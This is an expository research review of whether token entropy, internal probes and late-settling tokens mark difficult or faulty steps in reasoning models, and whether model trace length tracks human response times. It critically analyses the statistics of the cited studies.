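| *Demystifying Entropy-based Selection* | Sentences deleted after writing | Six reasoning models | Answer without further reasoning |

A short calculation explains much of the disagreement over single tokens. Suppose the model writes a token that had probability *p*. Let *v* be the chance of a right answer after that token, and *u* the average chance after the alternatives. Before the model draws the token, the chance is *pv* + (1 − *p*)*u*. Writing the token therefore changes the chance of success by

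(1 − p)(v − u).

Entropy is related to the first factor, which is large when the alternatives are likely. The replacement test used by Li and colleagues mainly measures the second, which is large when an alternative would spoil the answer. Resampling measures the product of the two. The invented figures below show how differently these three approaches can rate the same tokens.

| Token | Probability | Success after it | Success after alternatives | Change when the model writes it |
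|---|---|---|---|---|
| "408" | 0.999 | 0.95 | 0.05 | 0.1 points |
| "Thus" | 0.30 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0 |
| "Wait" | 0.30 | 0.90 | 0.40 | 35 points |

A replacement test would probably flag "408", while entropy would flag "Thus" and "Wait". Only "Wait" greatly raises the model's chance of success. A token with a probability of 0.99 can't change that chance by more than one percentage point, so only an uncertain token can change it by a lot. But not every uncertain token does, as "Thus" shows.

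The limit applies to single tokens, not whole sentences. If each of 20 tokens has a probability of 0.97, the model will write that exact sentence only 54% of the time. The chance of success could therefore change substantially over the sentence even though no position has an entropy much above 0.13 nats. This is one reason results for sentences and tokens can differ.

The differences between models are harder to assess. Li and colleagues, Zhang, Min and colleagues, and Jiang and colleagues all used models that were not writing long reasoning traces. A model writing a short solution has little opportunity to correct a bad token, while one writing a long trace may correct it much later. Replacing a single token could therefore change the answer less often in a reasoning model.

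To find out, researchers would have to resample long traces from positions across the full range of entropy. Generating 100 completions from every position in a 10,000-token trace, at an average of 5,000 tokens each, would take 5 billion tokens. A random sample of 200 positions would take 100 million.

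## Whether uncertainty tracks difficulty and mistakes

Resampling a trace from hundreds of positions takes a lot of compute, so many researchers analyze finished responses instead. They check whether the model was more uncertain on difficult questions than on easy ones, in wrong responses than in right ones, or at faulty steps than at sound ones. An uncertainty score can do well in one of these comparisons and badly in another.

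### Difficult questions and wrong responses

Zhou and colleagues tested how well certainty separates right from wrong responses to the same question, and how well it separates easier from harder questions. Both tests used the same traces from five reasoning models on AIME 2024, AIME 2025 and GPQA, and scored each response by the average certainty of its tokens. For responses, they calculated an AUROC within each question that had both right and wrong responses, then averaged over questions. For questions, they took pairs and measured how often the model was more certain on the one it answered correctly more often. Guessing would score 0.5 on both tests.

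| Model | Questions, logit gap | Responses, logit gap | Questions, entropy | Responses, entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 0.764 | 0.674 | 0.647 | 0.499 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.758 | 0.647 | 0.643 | 0.502 |
| Gemma 4-E4B | 0.776 | 0.656 | 0.774 | 0.666 |
| Gemma 4-26B-A4B | 0.732 | 0.568 | 0.623 | 0.482 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 0.668 | 0.529 | 0.632 | 0.510 |
| Average | 0.740 | 0.615 | 0.664 | 0.532 |

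Certainty was better at ranking questions than at ranking responses in every model. In GPT-OSS-20B, it barely distinguished right responses from wrong ones. Average entropy was close to chance at ranking responses in four of the five models.

The measures score higher at ranking questions than at ranking responses partly because of which questions were tested. These included questions that a model always or never solved, which are the easiest to tell apart. When Zhou and colleagues kept only questions with both right and wrong responses, the logit gap's average score for ranking questions fell from 0.740 to 0.666. That is still higher than its score for responses, but the difference could be due to chance. Entropy's average score for questions fell from 0.664 to 0.608, still clearly above its 0.532 for responses.

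Many studies instead calculate a single AUROC across all responses to all questions. For the logit gap, this gave 0.799, while comparing only responses to the same question gave 0.583. On average, 99% of the pairs of right and wrong responses came from different questions, mostly because there were many questions. With 100 equally difficult questions, only 1% of pairs would come from the same question, and differences in difficulty lower that share further.

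Information about the question also appears earlier than information about the response. The first 1,000 tokens ranked questions almost as well as the whole response did, but short openings were close to chance at ranking responses. The final answer's tokens ranked responses best, with an average AUROC of 0.633.

Zhou and colleagues used this difference to save computation. Their method samples fewer responses when the model is certain in the openings, then gives more weight in the vote to responses where it is certain at the end. Compared with a majority vote among 256 responses, the method used 82.4% fewer tokens and raised accuracy from 78.71% to 79.54%. All of the saving came from using certainty in the openings, and weighting the votes added 1.1 percentage points to accuracy.

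These results don't rule out a spike of uncertainty at the mistake itself. If the 20 tokens around a mistake each had 2 nats of extra entropy, the average over a 10,000-token trace would rise by only 0.004 nats.

### A stronger link in shorter solutions

In *REWIND*, Ding, Wang and colleagues (2026) found a closer link between entropy and mistakes in Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a mathematics model that writes much shorter solutions than a reasoning model. They sampled 20 responses to each problem in MATH-500 and used three entropy scores to pick out the wrong ones. The AUROC was 0.746 for a response's average entropy, 0.724 for the largest rise in entropy between neighboring tokens, and 0.677 for the highest entropy at any token.

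These figures pool 9,951 responses to 500 problems, so a high score partly reflects which problems were difficult. But the researchers also compared right and wrong responses within each of the 463 problems that had both. Average entropy was higher in the wrong responses on 88% of these problems, and the median increase was 84%.

The 88% compares averages over several responses, which vary less than single responses, so it can't be read as an AUROC. If each problem had ten right and ten wrong responses, with entropies that followed bell curves of equal width, an AUROC of about 0.65 for single responses would be enough to produce the 88%. With 17 right and three wrong, it would take about 0.70. The signal within a problem is therefore probably weaker than 0.746 suggests, but stronger than Zhou and colleagues found for entropy in most of their models.

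Long responses also count for more in this comparison, because the researchers averaged over all the tokens in each group. If nine wrong responses had 500 tokens each at 0.18 nats, and a tenth had 3,000 tokens at 1 nat, the group's average would be 0.51 nats, even though nine of the ten were no more uncertain than a typical right response.

*REWIND* also reports evidence against a simple link between entropy and difficulty. Wrong responses had lower entropy on problems the model usually failed than on problems it usually solved. A model that makes the same mistake in nearly every attempt may make it confidently, so entropy is probably least useful for detecting the most consistent errors.

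The highest single-token entropy did worst, which is further evidence against the idea that one very uncertain token signals a mistake. Even its modest AUROC may partly reflect length, because a longer response has more chances to contain an extreme value.

### How uncertainty changes over a trace

An average also discards the order of the tokens. Grünefeld, Højer and colleagues (2026) kept some of that order in *Tracing Uncertainty in Language Model "Reasoning"*. They measured three kinds of uncertainty at every position, both for the next token and for the model's eventual answer, which gave six curves per trace. They described each curve by its early, middle and late averages, its slope, and how closely it followed a straight line. A simple classifier then used these 30 numbers to predict whether the answer was right.

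The classifier's AUROC on GSM8K was between 0.73 and 0.81 for five models with 0.5 to 8 billion parameters. On ProntoQA, a set of logic puzzles, it was 0.80 for the largest model but only 0.52 and 0.55 for two of the smaller ones. When the classifier used only the first 300 tokens of each GSM8K trace, its best AUROC was still 0.80, so the researchers suggest that errors can be detected early.

Each model answered each question once, always choosing the most probable token, so every comparison was between different questions. The opening of a trace may therefore have indicated a difficult question instead, as in the results of Zhou and colleagues, rather than an error. For a grade-school problem, 300 tokens can also cover most of the solution.

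Other researchers report that entropy falls further in correct traces than in incorrect ones. *ERR+* (2026) reports that entropy in correct traces keeps falling after an initial period of exploration, while incorrect traces stay uncertain. *InfoDensity* found that correct traces ended at lower entropy than incorrect ones in all five models it tested, though the decline was weaker for two Qwen3 models on some problem sets. Both papers average over many problems, so the difference may arise partly because correct traces come more often from easy problems.

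In *Unveiling the Entropy Dynamics of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Xu, He and colleagues (2026) measured uncertainty about the answer instead of the next token. After each reasoning step, they had the model give an answer and averaged the entropy over the answer's tokens. In the theater example, this average might be near zero after "so the answer is 402", even though the model could start its next sentence in many ways.

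Across 100 problems, uncertainty about the answer typically stayed high and then dropped. The drop came 30–34% of the way through the trace on easy problems and 52–56% on difficult ones. For Qwen3-4B-Thinking, accuracy was below 20% before the drop and above 60% after it. The average curve makes the change look more sudden than it was, because the traces were aligned at their steepest drop before averaging, but some individual traces also show abrupt drops.

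A late drop in uncertainty was associated with wrong answers (correlations between −0.26 and −0.45). The timing of the drop therefore carries some information about both difficulty and correctness. But the timing alone can't identify a difficult step, because a model may need several such steps before the answer becomes clear.

### Looking for the faulty step

*InfoDensity* uses the human labels in ProcessBench to test whether a sound step leaves the model less uncertain than the step before it. It measures how much average entropy fell from the previous step, and uses that fall to separate sound steps from first errors. The AUROC was between 0.49 and 0.53, where 0.5 is chance, in five models with 1.5 to 30 billion parameters.

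This is strong evidence against using a single change in entropy to detect errors. The level of entropy might still be informative, because a faulty step that followed an equally uncertain one would show no change. The solutions also came from other models, so the entropies measure how predictable the text was to a model reading it, which may differ from the uncertainty of the model that wrote it.

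*Revisiting the Uniform Information Density Hypothesis in LLM Reasoning* (2025) marked entropy peaks in case studies of Qwen3-8B on AIME 2025, defined as steps whose entropy was more than two standard deviations above the trace's average. These peaks alone were not enough to tell correct traces from incorrect ones. Words such as "But" and "Wait" were sometimes more common in the correct traces.

Grünefeld and colleagues give an example in which a peak in uncertainty coincided with an error. Qwen3-0.6B had to work out how much more likely one outcome of rolling a die was than another. It correctly found probabilities of 50% and 25%, then considered both their difference and their ratio. At about token 500 it settled on the ratio, which led it to answer 200% instead of the correct 25%. Uncertainty at that point was about 2.4 times the average of the surrounding 200 tokens.

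But the trace had many earlier peaks. In both this trace and a correct one, the largest peaks came at the opening and at the heading "Final Answer", so looking for the highest peak would not have located the error.

Ding, Wang and colleagues tested a more modest use of peaks, as places to restart a solution. Their method has four steps:

1. Find the token with the highest entropy.
2. Look back up to five tokens for the largest rise in entropy.
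3. Move the cut back to a nearby delimiter, such as a punctuation mark, if there is one.
4. Write a new ending from there, and keep or reject it according to the model's own probabilities.

Guided revision raised the accuracy of Qwen2.5-Math-7B on MATH-500 to 77.6%, compared with 72.6% for a method that cut at random places. The comparison slightly favors the guided method, because it added its revision to ten random ones in each block of text and so had an extra chance to repair the solution. The researchers also report that the look-back and the alignment with delimiters both helped.

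Restarting from any point before an error gives the model a chance to avoid it, even if the uncertain token at that point was harmless. A successful restart therefore doesn't show that the error was at that token.

### A probe trained on difficulty ratings

The network's internal activity may contain information about difficulty that its next-token probabilities leave out. Lee, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Probing the Difficulty Perception Mechanism of Large Language Models*, looked for it with a linear probe. They took the network's internal state at the last token of a question, which is a list of thousands of numbers, and calculated

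predicted difficulty = w · h + b

where h is the internal state, w is a list of weights and b is a constant. The researchers chose the weights and the constant to reproduce the difficulty ratings in DeepMath, a collection of mathematics problems, as closely as possible. They describe these ratings as human annotations.

The table shows rank correlations with difficulty ratings. For MATH-500, the researchers used the probe without retraining it.

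| Model | Probe, DeepMath | First-token entropy, DeepMath | Probe, MATH-500 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.85 | 0.60 | 0.47 |
| Distilled Qwen, 7 billion | 0.87 | 0.39 | 0.25 |
| Llama 3.1-8B | 0.82 | 0.18 | 0.41 |

The probe did much better than entropy on DeepMath, but the comparison favors the probe because it has thousands of weights fitted to the same kind of ratings it was tested on. The entropy is a single number from the start of the response, where it mostly reflects uncertainty about how to begin. Entropy averaged over the whole response might have done better. The probe's lower correlations on MATH-500 also suggest that part of what it learned was specific to DeepMath.

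Lee, Yin and colleagues then checked how much each measure adds to the other. With the probe's prediction held fixed, entropy was almost uncorrelated with difficulty in the distilled model and Llama, but still had a correlation of 0.37 in Qwen2.5. With entropy, question length and topic held fixed, the probe clearly added information in two of the three models, with correlations of 0.43 in the distilled model and 0.29 in Llama, but only 0.10 in Qwen2.5.

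Problems that people find difficult may be easy for the model. *LLMs Encode Their Failures* (2026) trained probes to predict difficulty for students, based on exam results, and the model's own success rate. The probes scored 0.83 to 0.87 for student difficulty, but only 0.40 to 0.64 for the model's success rate. In GPT-OSS, the model's success became harder to predict as its reasoning effort increased.

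*LLMs Encode How Difficult Problems Are* (2025) reports a similar gap, with correlations of up to 0.88 for human difficulty and 0.58 for difficulty estimated from language models' success rates. The figures come from different problem sets, and the success rates are noisy, so some of the gap may not reflect what the models represent. Still, a probe trained on human ratings may predict what people find difficult better than what the model is likely to get wrong.

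### The probe at single tokens

Lee, Yin and colleagues also applied the probe at each token of a response. In their examples, its difficulty readings were high at numbers, where entropy was mostly near zero. They argue that numbers deserve attention because a wrong one can spoil all the reasoning that follows. The low entropy fits the earlier finding that digits are the most certain kind of token, and the high difficulty readings suggest that a step can be demanding even when entropy is low.

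The examples are too few to establish this, and the researchers trained the probe on the difficulty of whole questions, at the last token before the response, not on the difficulty of individual steps. When a token is a number, the model's internal state also encodes that fact, which alone could raise or lower the probe's reading. A simple check would be to apply the probe to trivial arithmetic. High readings at the "6" in "2 × 3 = 6" would show that the probe responds to numbers rather than difficulty.

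The probe's behavior over a response also suggests that it mainly reflects the question. When the researchers cut off Qwen2.5's responses at different points, the predicted difficulty barely changed over the first three quarters and fell only at the end, after the model had solved the problem. A measure of individual steps should vary more as the model moves between easy and difficult parts, although four widely spaced readings could miss brief changes.

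The researchers also tried to change the difficulty signal directly by strengthening or weakening selected attention heads, the parts of an attention layer that each gather information from earlier tokens. They measured the effect with separately trained probes. In the distilled model, a change intended to make problems seem easier lowered the predicted difficulty by 0.65, compared with 0.07 for random heads. But in Qwen2.5, changing random heads lowered it by 0.37, more than the 0.14 from changing the selected heads. It is therefore much less certain which heads produce the signal than that the signal exists.

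### Tokens that settle late

A probe needs ratings to learn from. Chen, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *Think Deep, Not Just Long*, proposed a measure of effort that doesn't. It follows how a prediction develops as it passes through the layers of the network:

1. Apply the network's final decoding step after each layer to get that layer's own prediction.
2. Measure how far this prediction is from the final one, using the Jensen–Shannon divergence. This is the average KL divergence of the two predictions from their mean. In bits, it runs from 0 for identical predictions to 1 for predictions with no overlap.
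3. Find the earliest layer where the divergence is 0.5 or less. This is where the prediction settles.
4. Call the token a deep-thinking token if it settles in roughly the last 15% of the layers. In a network with 36 layers, that means layer 31 or later.

Suppose the final layer is certain of "408", so the token's entropy is zero. An earlier layer meets the 0.5 threshold once it gives "408" a probability of about 0.3. If no layer before the 31st does so, "408" is a deep-thinking token. Entropy describes only the final prediction, so it would also be zero if the network had favored "408" from an early layer.

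The researchers illustrate which tokens settle late with one response from GPT-OSS-120B. Function words and fixed phrases, such as "and", "is" and "boxed", often settled early. Tokens after operators such as "+" and "=" settled late, as did the answers "13" and "(D)". The answer "13" settled earlier when the model repeated it, as we would expect if the network worked out the number once and then copied it.

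This pattern is almost the reverse of the entropy pattern, but it comes from a single response. Reflective words may settle late too. In the layer-by-layer study of DeepSeek's distilled 7-billion-parameter model, "Wait" became likely only in the last few layers. Late settling may partly reflect how the network stores information, because the final decoding step doesn't always suit earlier layers.

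### How well late settling predicts accuracy

Chen, Peng and colleagues calculated the share of deep-thinking tokens in each response from eight model variants on four problem sets. They sorted the responses into five groups by this share and correlated it with the groups' accuracy. The average correlation was 0.687, compared with 0.605 for self-certainty and 0.571 for low entropy. The correlation for deep-thinking tokens was negative in only two of the 32 combinations of model and problem set. Longer responses tended to be less accurate, with an average correlation of −0.594 between length and accuracy.

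These correlations may overstate the underlying relationship. If accuracy rose steadily from 58% in the lowest group to 62% in the highest, the correlation would be close to 1, but the share would be almost useless for judging a single response. With five points, a correlation must exceed about 0.88 to be significant by the usual test, and 12 of the 32 did. The groups also mixed responses to different questions, so the results have the same weakness as a pooled AUROC.

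The result also depends on how the researchers measured distance. When they used KL divergence instead of Jensen–Shannon divergence, the correlation for GPT-OSS-120B on AIME 2025 changed from 0.869 to −0.698. They attribute this to numerical instability in KL divergence.

A higher share of deep-thinking tokens doesn't necessarily mean more of them. In one pair of responses to the same problem, the right one had 3,725 tokens, of which 19.0% (about 700) were deep-thinking, and the wrong one had 27,724, of which 13.9% (about 3,900) were. The wrong response may have had a lower share simply because it contained more ordinary wording. GPT-OSS-120B also had a lower share at higher reasoning levels, although it was more accurate there.

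A test that selects among responses to the same question is more informative. The researchers sampled 48 responses per question, kept the half with the highest share of deep-thinking tokens, and took a majority vote. With GPT-OSS-120B on AIME 2025, accuracy was 94.7%, compared with 92.7% for a vote among all 48 and 87.3% when they chose the half by self-certainty. On GPQA, choosing by self-certainty gave higher accuracy, 76.0% compared with 74.7% for deep-thinking tokens. AIME 2025 has only 30 problems, so the two-point gain over the full vote is less than one problem.

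The selection used only the first 50 tokens of each response, and using more did not improve it. Few responses reach a difficult calculation that early, so the share measured there probably did not reflect the difficulty of the steps that produced the answer.

### Testing these signals on individual steps

To show that a signal marks faulty steps, researchers need to know where the faults are. *The Error You See Is Not the Error You Made* (2026) evaluates methods for finding them with a strict score. The score is the harmonic mean of the share of correct traces that a method judges error-free and the share of faulty traces in which it finds exactly the first wrong step. A method that never reports an error therefore scores zero, and one that clears 80% of correct traces but finds only 30% of first errors scores 0.44.

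Another difficulty is that an error may become visible only after the step that caused it. Suppose a model misreads the theater problem and assumes that every row has 6 fewer seats. The first wrong number would be 306, from 17 × 18, even though the multiplication is correct. An uncertainty signal at "306" would mark the result of the misreading rather than the misreading itself.

Such a test should use the model's own traces and compare attempts at the same problem. Researchers could sample many solutions to the theater problem, find where the model first works out 17 × 24 in each, and compare the right results with the wrong ones. If, at the same entropy, wrong results settled later or had higher probe readings, the internal signal would provide information that entropy misses. Comparing numbers only with numbers would also keep a signal from scoring well just because it differs between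 kinds of token.

A step can be difficult for the model even when the model gets it right. The same samples could be used to measure difficulty by counting how often the model gets each step wrong. A multiplication it gets wrong in 30 of 100 attempts is harder for it than one it gets wrong once. If late settling reflects difficulty, it should be more common on the harder multiplication, even in the attempts where the model gets it right.

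## Whether people slow down at the same points

A model's error rate at a step measures how hard the step is for the model. To find out whether people struggle at the same steps, researchers would have to time people at each step of a solution and compare those times with the model's uncertainty. In the theater problem, they would compare the seconds people spend on "17 × 24 = 408" and on "Wait, the front row has 6 fewer" with the model's entropy at each.

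The studies below timed people over whole problems and counted the tokens in whole reasoning traces, so they can't show whether people and models spend extra effort on the same steps.

### Agreement over whole problems

In *The cost of thinking is similar between large reasoning models and humans* (2025), de Varda, D'Elia and colleagues gave people and reasoning models the same problems and compared people's response times with the number of reasoning tokens the models wrote. They counted tokens instead of timing the models because processing time depends more on hardware than on the model's effort, as MIT News' *The cost of thinking* explains.

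The problems came from seven tasks: arithmetic in digits, arithmetic in words, syllogisms, formal logic, relational reasoning, intuitive reasoning and ARC puzzles. In an ARC puzzle, the solver works out how one colored grid turns into another and applies the same rule to a new grid.

*Humans and AI respond similarly to task difficulty* (Davidson, 2025) reports correlations of 0.34 to 0.89, depending on the task, between people's average time on a problem and the length of the trace. For DeepSeek-R1, *Effort as Ceiling, Not Dial* (Hu and Wang, 2026) reports an average correlation of 0.57 within tasks and a correlation of 0.97 across tasks.

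A correlation of 0.57 means that trace length accounts for about a third of the variation in people's times. The correlation of 0.97 is based on only seven tasks, and much of it comes from large differences between tasks. Arithmetic took both people and models the least effort, and ARC puzzles took the most. People also have to fill in a grid to answer an ARC puzzle, so they spend some of their time entering the answer.

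Later studies tested other kinds of judgment. In *Thinking effort aligns between humans and reasoning models in abductive reasoning*, 120 people read the beginning and end of short stories and chose the better of two explanations for what happened in between. A model can learn which forms of syllogism are hard, but these stories have no formal structure that would indicate which ones are hard.

Davidson showed 1,854 people pairs of invented social media posts and had them choose which post in each pair was more likely to violate a hate-speech policy, a judgment with no objectively correct answer. *Pseudowords as probes* (Chen, Loca and colleagues, 2026) used made-up Italian words. In one trial, people and models chose whether "enfi" or "mavinchi" was closer in meaning to "alcolismo" (alcoholism).

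| Study | What the researchers correlated | Correlation of human time with trace length |
|---|---|---|
| *Thinking effort aligns between humans and reasoning models in abductive reasoning* | 160 stories, with the effect of length removed | 0.23 to 0.55 for seven reasoning models |
| Davidson | Single decisions | 0.15 to 0.19 for six models |
| Davidson | Averages for each combination of offensive language | 0.85 to 0.93 for six models |
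| Chen and colleagues | 50 word choices in each of two experiments | −0.10 to 0.28 for two models |

Reasoning training may explain only part of the agreement on the stories. DeepSeek-V3, which lacks that training, reached a correlation of 0.20, compared with 0.33 for DeepSeek-R1, and the difference could be due to chance. The length of a single trace is a noisy measure. With GPT-OSS-20B, the correlation was 0.41 using one attempt per story and 0.55 using the average length of 25 sampled attempts.

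The two sets of figures from Davidson differ so much because of averaging. Seven types of language, ranging from no slurs to racist slurs, give 28 combinations, with nearly 1,000 decisions each on average. Averaging that many decisions shrinks random variation to about a thirtieth. People and models therefore agree closely on which kinds of comparison take a long time, but the length of one trace is a poor predictor of how long one person took over the same pair.

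The result for made-up words is inconclusive. Only one of the eight correlations was statistically reliable (0.28, for OpenAI's o4-mini), and eight tests at the usual 5% level have a 34% chance of producing at least one false positive. But a study with 50 items would detect a true correlation of 0.3 only a little more than half the time, so these experiments can't rule out a relationship as strong as the weaker ones found with the stories. Participants also made an intuitive choice, which may involve little step-by-step reasoning.

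### Objections and replies

Vankov, Adolfi and colleagues (2026), in *Correlations without causation do not support claims of human–LLM reasoning alignment*, objected that correlations can't show that people and models reason alike. They ran gpt-oss-120b on six of the tasks with traces of different lengths, including no trace. In five of the six, accuracy hardly changed. They suggest that models reproduce a pattern in their training data, where harder problems came with longer solutions, without needing the extra tokens.

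The experiment is good evidence that the model could solve most of these problems without a long trace, but it doesn't show that trace length is unrelated to difficulty. A person may spend longer checking a large sum even when their first answer was right, and that time would reflect how hard the sum looked. However, if the model would have been right without the long trace, the number of tokens is a doubtful measure of how much thinking the problem required.

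Hu and Wang describe two other criticisms. Dujmović compared people and models to a bird and a car, and argued that similar behavior doesn't imply a shared mechanism. Y. Hu argued that reasoning tokens may help the model produce later tokens without recording the computation that leads to the answer.

De Varda and colleagues replied that they were comparing how people and models allocate effort, which doesn't require the same internal process. They also argued that a trace need not be a transparent record, just as people's spoken accounts of their thinking are not. MIT News reports that the researchers had noticed errors and nonsense in traces that ended in correct answers. The reply answers Dujmović's objection but limits what the correlations can show, because if the text isn't a faithful record, a "Wait" in the trace may not be where the model did its hardest work.

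Davidson's experiment is relevant to the objection about training data because Davidson deliberately varied the difficulty. When both posts contained the same type of slur, which removed the most obvious basis for a decision, people took 31% longer and the six models wrote 51% to 306% more reasoning tokens. The posts were new and the inputs were similar in length, so remembered solutions probably don't explain the result. However, Davidson concedes that the models may have learned a general habit of writing more about close comparisons.

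To test whether the agreement depends on reasoning effort, Hu and Wang ran GPT-OSS-20B and GPT-OSS-120B at low, medium and high settings. The correlation across six tasks was about 0.89 at every setting, and the correlations within tasks barely changed.

This is weaker evidence of stability than it seems, because the effort setting had little effect on trace length, and almost none in arithmetic. According to the paper's method section, unchanged agreement would be uninformative if the setting failed to change the length. The statistical tests were also inconclusive, with the data only a little over twice as probable if effort did not affect agreement as if it did.

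Training may have a larger influence. Hu and Wang cite an earlier finding that the average correlation was 0.64 in models trained with reinforcement learning and 0.34 in smaller models trained to imitate their traces. Many of the published entropy measurements come from DeepSeek's distilled models, which learned this way. Their uncertain tokens may therefore be a poor guide to how closely other reasoning models resemble people.

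### Successful and failed attempts at the same puzzle

A correlation across problems also doesn't show what people and models do with the extra time. *Humans Disengage, Reasoning Models Persist* (Wang, 2026) examined this with 400 ARC puzzles. Five reasoning models tended to write longer traces on puzzles that took people longer, but the rank correlations were only 0.16 to 0.30. Wang then compared successful and failed attempts at the same puzzle, which controls for puzzle difficulty.

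People's successful attempts lasted about 27% longer than their failed ones. The models' traces were longer when they failed. Their ratio of successful to failed length was about half the human ratio, which implies that their successful traces were roughly a third shorter than their failed ones.

Some people probably gave up early. The fastest quarter of failed attempts had a median of 16 changes to the grid, compared with 79 for the slowest quarter. When Wang accounted for the number of changes, the time difference between success and failure shrank by about half. Longer successful attempts thus involved more work on the grid.

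The evidence for the models is less direct because each model attempted each puzzle only once. Wang therefore had to compare a model that solved a puzzle with a different model that failed it. Having one model attempt the same puzzle repeatedly would show whether its failed attempts are longer than its successful ones.

The pattern was similar in an intuitive reasoning task, although people's successful attempts were only about 10% longer, a difference that could be due to chance. In a relational reasoning task, successful attempts were longer for both people and models when Wang analyzed the two groups separately. A joint analysis reversed the result for the models, but each model made only five to eight errors.

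Wang also counted hedging words such as "wait", "actually" and "hmm". At the same trace length, failed traces on the ARC puzzles had 0.43 more of them per 1,000 characters than successful ones, or about nine more in a trace of 20,000 characters. Hwang and colleagues also found a higher probability of "Wait" in wrong traces. Wang's result suggests that people and models can take a long time over a puzzle for different reasons. A person may be carrying out a solution that works, while a model may be repeatedly questioning a wrong one.

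### Longer traces can consist of predictable tokens

Every token adds one to trace length, whether the model's uncertainty at that token was high or low. A model can therefore produce longer traces on the problems that slow people down without being uncertain at the steps where people struggle.

Average token entropy can fall on a problem that takes people longer and produces a longer trace. Suppose people take longer over 347 × 286 than over 17 × 24. A model may write 40 tokens for the smaller product and 100 for the larger, because it writes out the partial products. If the first 40 tokens average 0.3 nats in both traces and the 60 extra digits and symbols, which are easier to predict, average 0.05 nats, the longer trace averages 0.15 nats, half as much as the shorter one.

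The extra tokens may also come after the difficult part. Goodfire's *Reasoning Theater* studied DeepSeek-R1, GPT-OSS-120B and several distilled models on multiple-choice questions, and found that models often keep writing out reasoning after they have internally settled on an answer, especially on easier tasks. "Wait" moments seemed to occur in responses where the model was actually uncertain, so reflective words may be more informative than length. But such a response contains many steps, and the hard one may not be next to the "Wait".

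The Decoder's *AI reasoning models think harder on easy problems than hard ones* describes a test in which researchers joined pairs of MATH-500 problems into single questions. If a model gave each problem its usual effort, its reasoning on the joined question should be as long as its reasoning on the two separate problems combined. None of the ten reasoning models behaved this way. Total length is therefore a poor guide to how much effort each problem took, and it would be even harder to work out from it how much effort each step took.

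### Where people slow down

Mental arithmetic offers a clearer comparison because psychologists know several features that slow people down. Hu and Wang examined four in data from 60 people: subtracting instead of adding, carrying, using three numbers instead of two, and using two-digit numbers instead of one-digit ones. They analyzed problems written in digits separately from those written in words, which gave eight comparisons. People were slower on the harder version in all eight, and six of the differences were statistically significant. Carrying slowed people clearly when the problem was in digits, but not when it was in words.

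The two GPT-OSS models wrote more tokens for the harder version in 47 of 48 comparisons. The larger model also reproduced the clear effect of carrying with digits. Using only 12 problems, Vankov and colleagues had reported that the same model wrote about as many tokens for two-digit sums as for one-digit sums. A small but consistent increase could fit both results.

Neither study measured entropy. Digits have the lowest average entropy of any kind of token, so people may slow down at a carry even though the model's entropy stays close to zero at every digit. To test this, researchers would have to measure the entropy of digits that depend on a carry separately from that of other digits.

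Reading times raise a different problem. Psychologists link the effort of reading a word to its surprisal, −ln *p*, where *p* is the word's probability given the earlier text. Gwak, Son and Kim (2025), in *Revisiting the Uniform Information Density Hypothesis in LLM Reasoning Traces*, describe a theory in which the total effort of processing a text is proportional to

s₁ᵏ + s₂ᵏ + … + sₙᵏ + cN

where each *s* is the surprisal of one word, N is the number of words, *c* is a positive constant and *k* is greater than 1. A word with a probability of 0.5 has a surprisal of 0.69 nats, and one with a probability of 0.01 has a surprisal of 4.61 nats. If *k* is 2, the less likely word adds 44 times as much to the surprisal part of the effort.

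Entropy is the average surprisal of the possible next tokens, weighted by the probability the model assigns to each. In text sampled at temperature 1, high-entropy positions therefore tend to contain surprising words. People reading such a trace may slow down at "Suppose" and "Wait" simply because they could not predict those words. Their reading times would then rise with the model's entropy even if neither word marked a hard step.

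Model uncertainty and human reading times may also match imperfectly for reasons unrelated to difficulty. Davidson reports that better language models have generally predicted human reading times more accurately, but that larger transformer models trained on more text don't follow this pattern. People may also read a short connective such as "so" quickly, even when the model had many alternatives.

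People also slow down when they have more options to choose from. Hick's law describes response time as

T = a + bH

where H is the entropy of the possible responses and *a* and *b* are constants. Going from two equally likely responses to four raises H by 0.69 nats, so it adds 0.69*b* to the time.

*A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition* (2025) tested this with Centaur, a version of the language model Llama trained on people's choices in psychology experiments. Centaur's response entropies helped predict nearly four million response times. A statistical model based on them accounted for 87% of the variation, compared with 77% for one based on traditional cognitive models and 75% for one based on ordinary Llama. Entropy alone explains less than these percentages, because they also include stable differences, such as those between people, that the statistical model fitted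 separately.

Hick's law is the closest link here between a language model's entropy and the time people take. However, people in such experiments choose between different responses, while the alternatives at a token may be "So" and "Thus". The law gives a reason to expect a pause when a person chooses between two methods, but little reason to expect one when two words would express the same decision.

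### How to compare individual steps

The answer would also depend on whether people solve the problem or only read a solution. The table gives plausible expectations for the theater problem, not measurements.

| Point in the working | Model's entropy | Person solving the problem | Person reading without checking |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Suppose" | High | Little extra time | Some extra time |
| "408" | Near zero | Much extra time | Little extra time |
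| "Wait" | High | Extra time if they had overlooked the front row | Some extra time |

Researchers could time people as they type their own solutions, or show them a finished solution one piece at a time and record when they ask for the next piece. They could also track eye movements, as *Individual Differences in Problem-Solving Behavior in Reasoning Tests* did to separate the time people spent on a visual problem from the time they spent on the answer options. People with higher reasoning ability spent a larger share of their time on the problem and typically looked at the options later.

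People's solutions show where they slow down while reasoning, but a model may predict those solutions poorly. *RealMath-Eval* (Mao, Xu and colleagues, 2026) compared 224 handwritten exam answers by high-school students with 224 answers to the same 14 problems by models instructed to write like students. At the end of each step, Qwen3-8B predicted the next token, and the researchers recorded the highest probability it gave to any token in the step that actually followed. A passage's score was the highest of these values across its steps, about 0.11 for the students and 0.33 for the models.

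Mao and colleagues measured only passages that contained errors, so the gap may be smaller for correct work. The score also tends to be higher for passages with more steps, because it is the highest value among them. But perplexity, a standard measure based on the probability of every token, showed a gap in the same direction.

If a model is uncertain throughout a student's solution, its uncertainty at one step may reflect how the student writes more than how hard the mathematics is. A model-written solution avoids this problem, but people reading it are following reasoning that isn't their own, and they may accept a product such as "408" without doing the multiplication.

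Researchers could avoid both problems by giving people and the model the same unfinished solution to continue. They could show the working up to "17 × 24 =" and time how long people take to supply the number. They could also stop at "408 seats." and ask whether the solution is complete or still needs correcting. They would measure the model's entropy at both points on text that people had also read, and people would have to do the step themselves.

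The comparison would need to allow for several other influences on time:

- **Length.** A longer piece takes longer to read or type, whatever its difficulty.
- **Surprisal.** People may pause at an unexpected word even when the reasoning is easy.
- **Clause endings.** A reader may pause there to put the parts of a sentence together. Connectives often come next, so a pause could line up with high entropy by accident.
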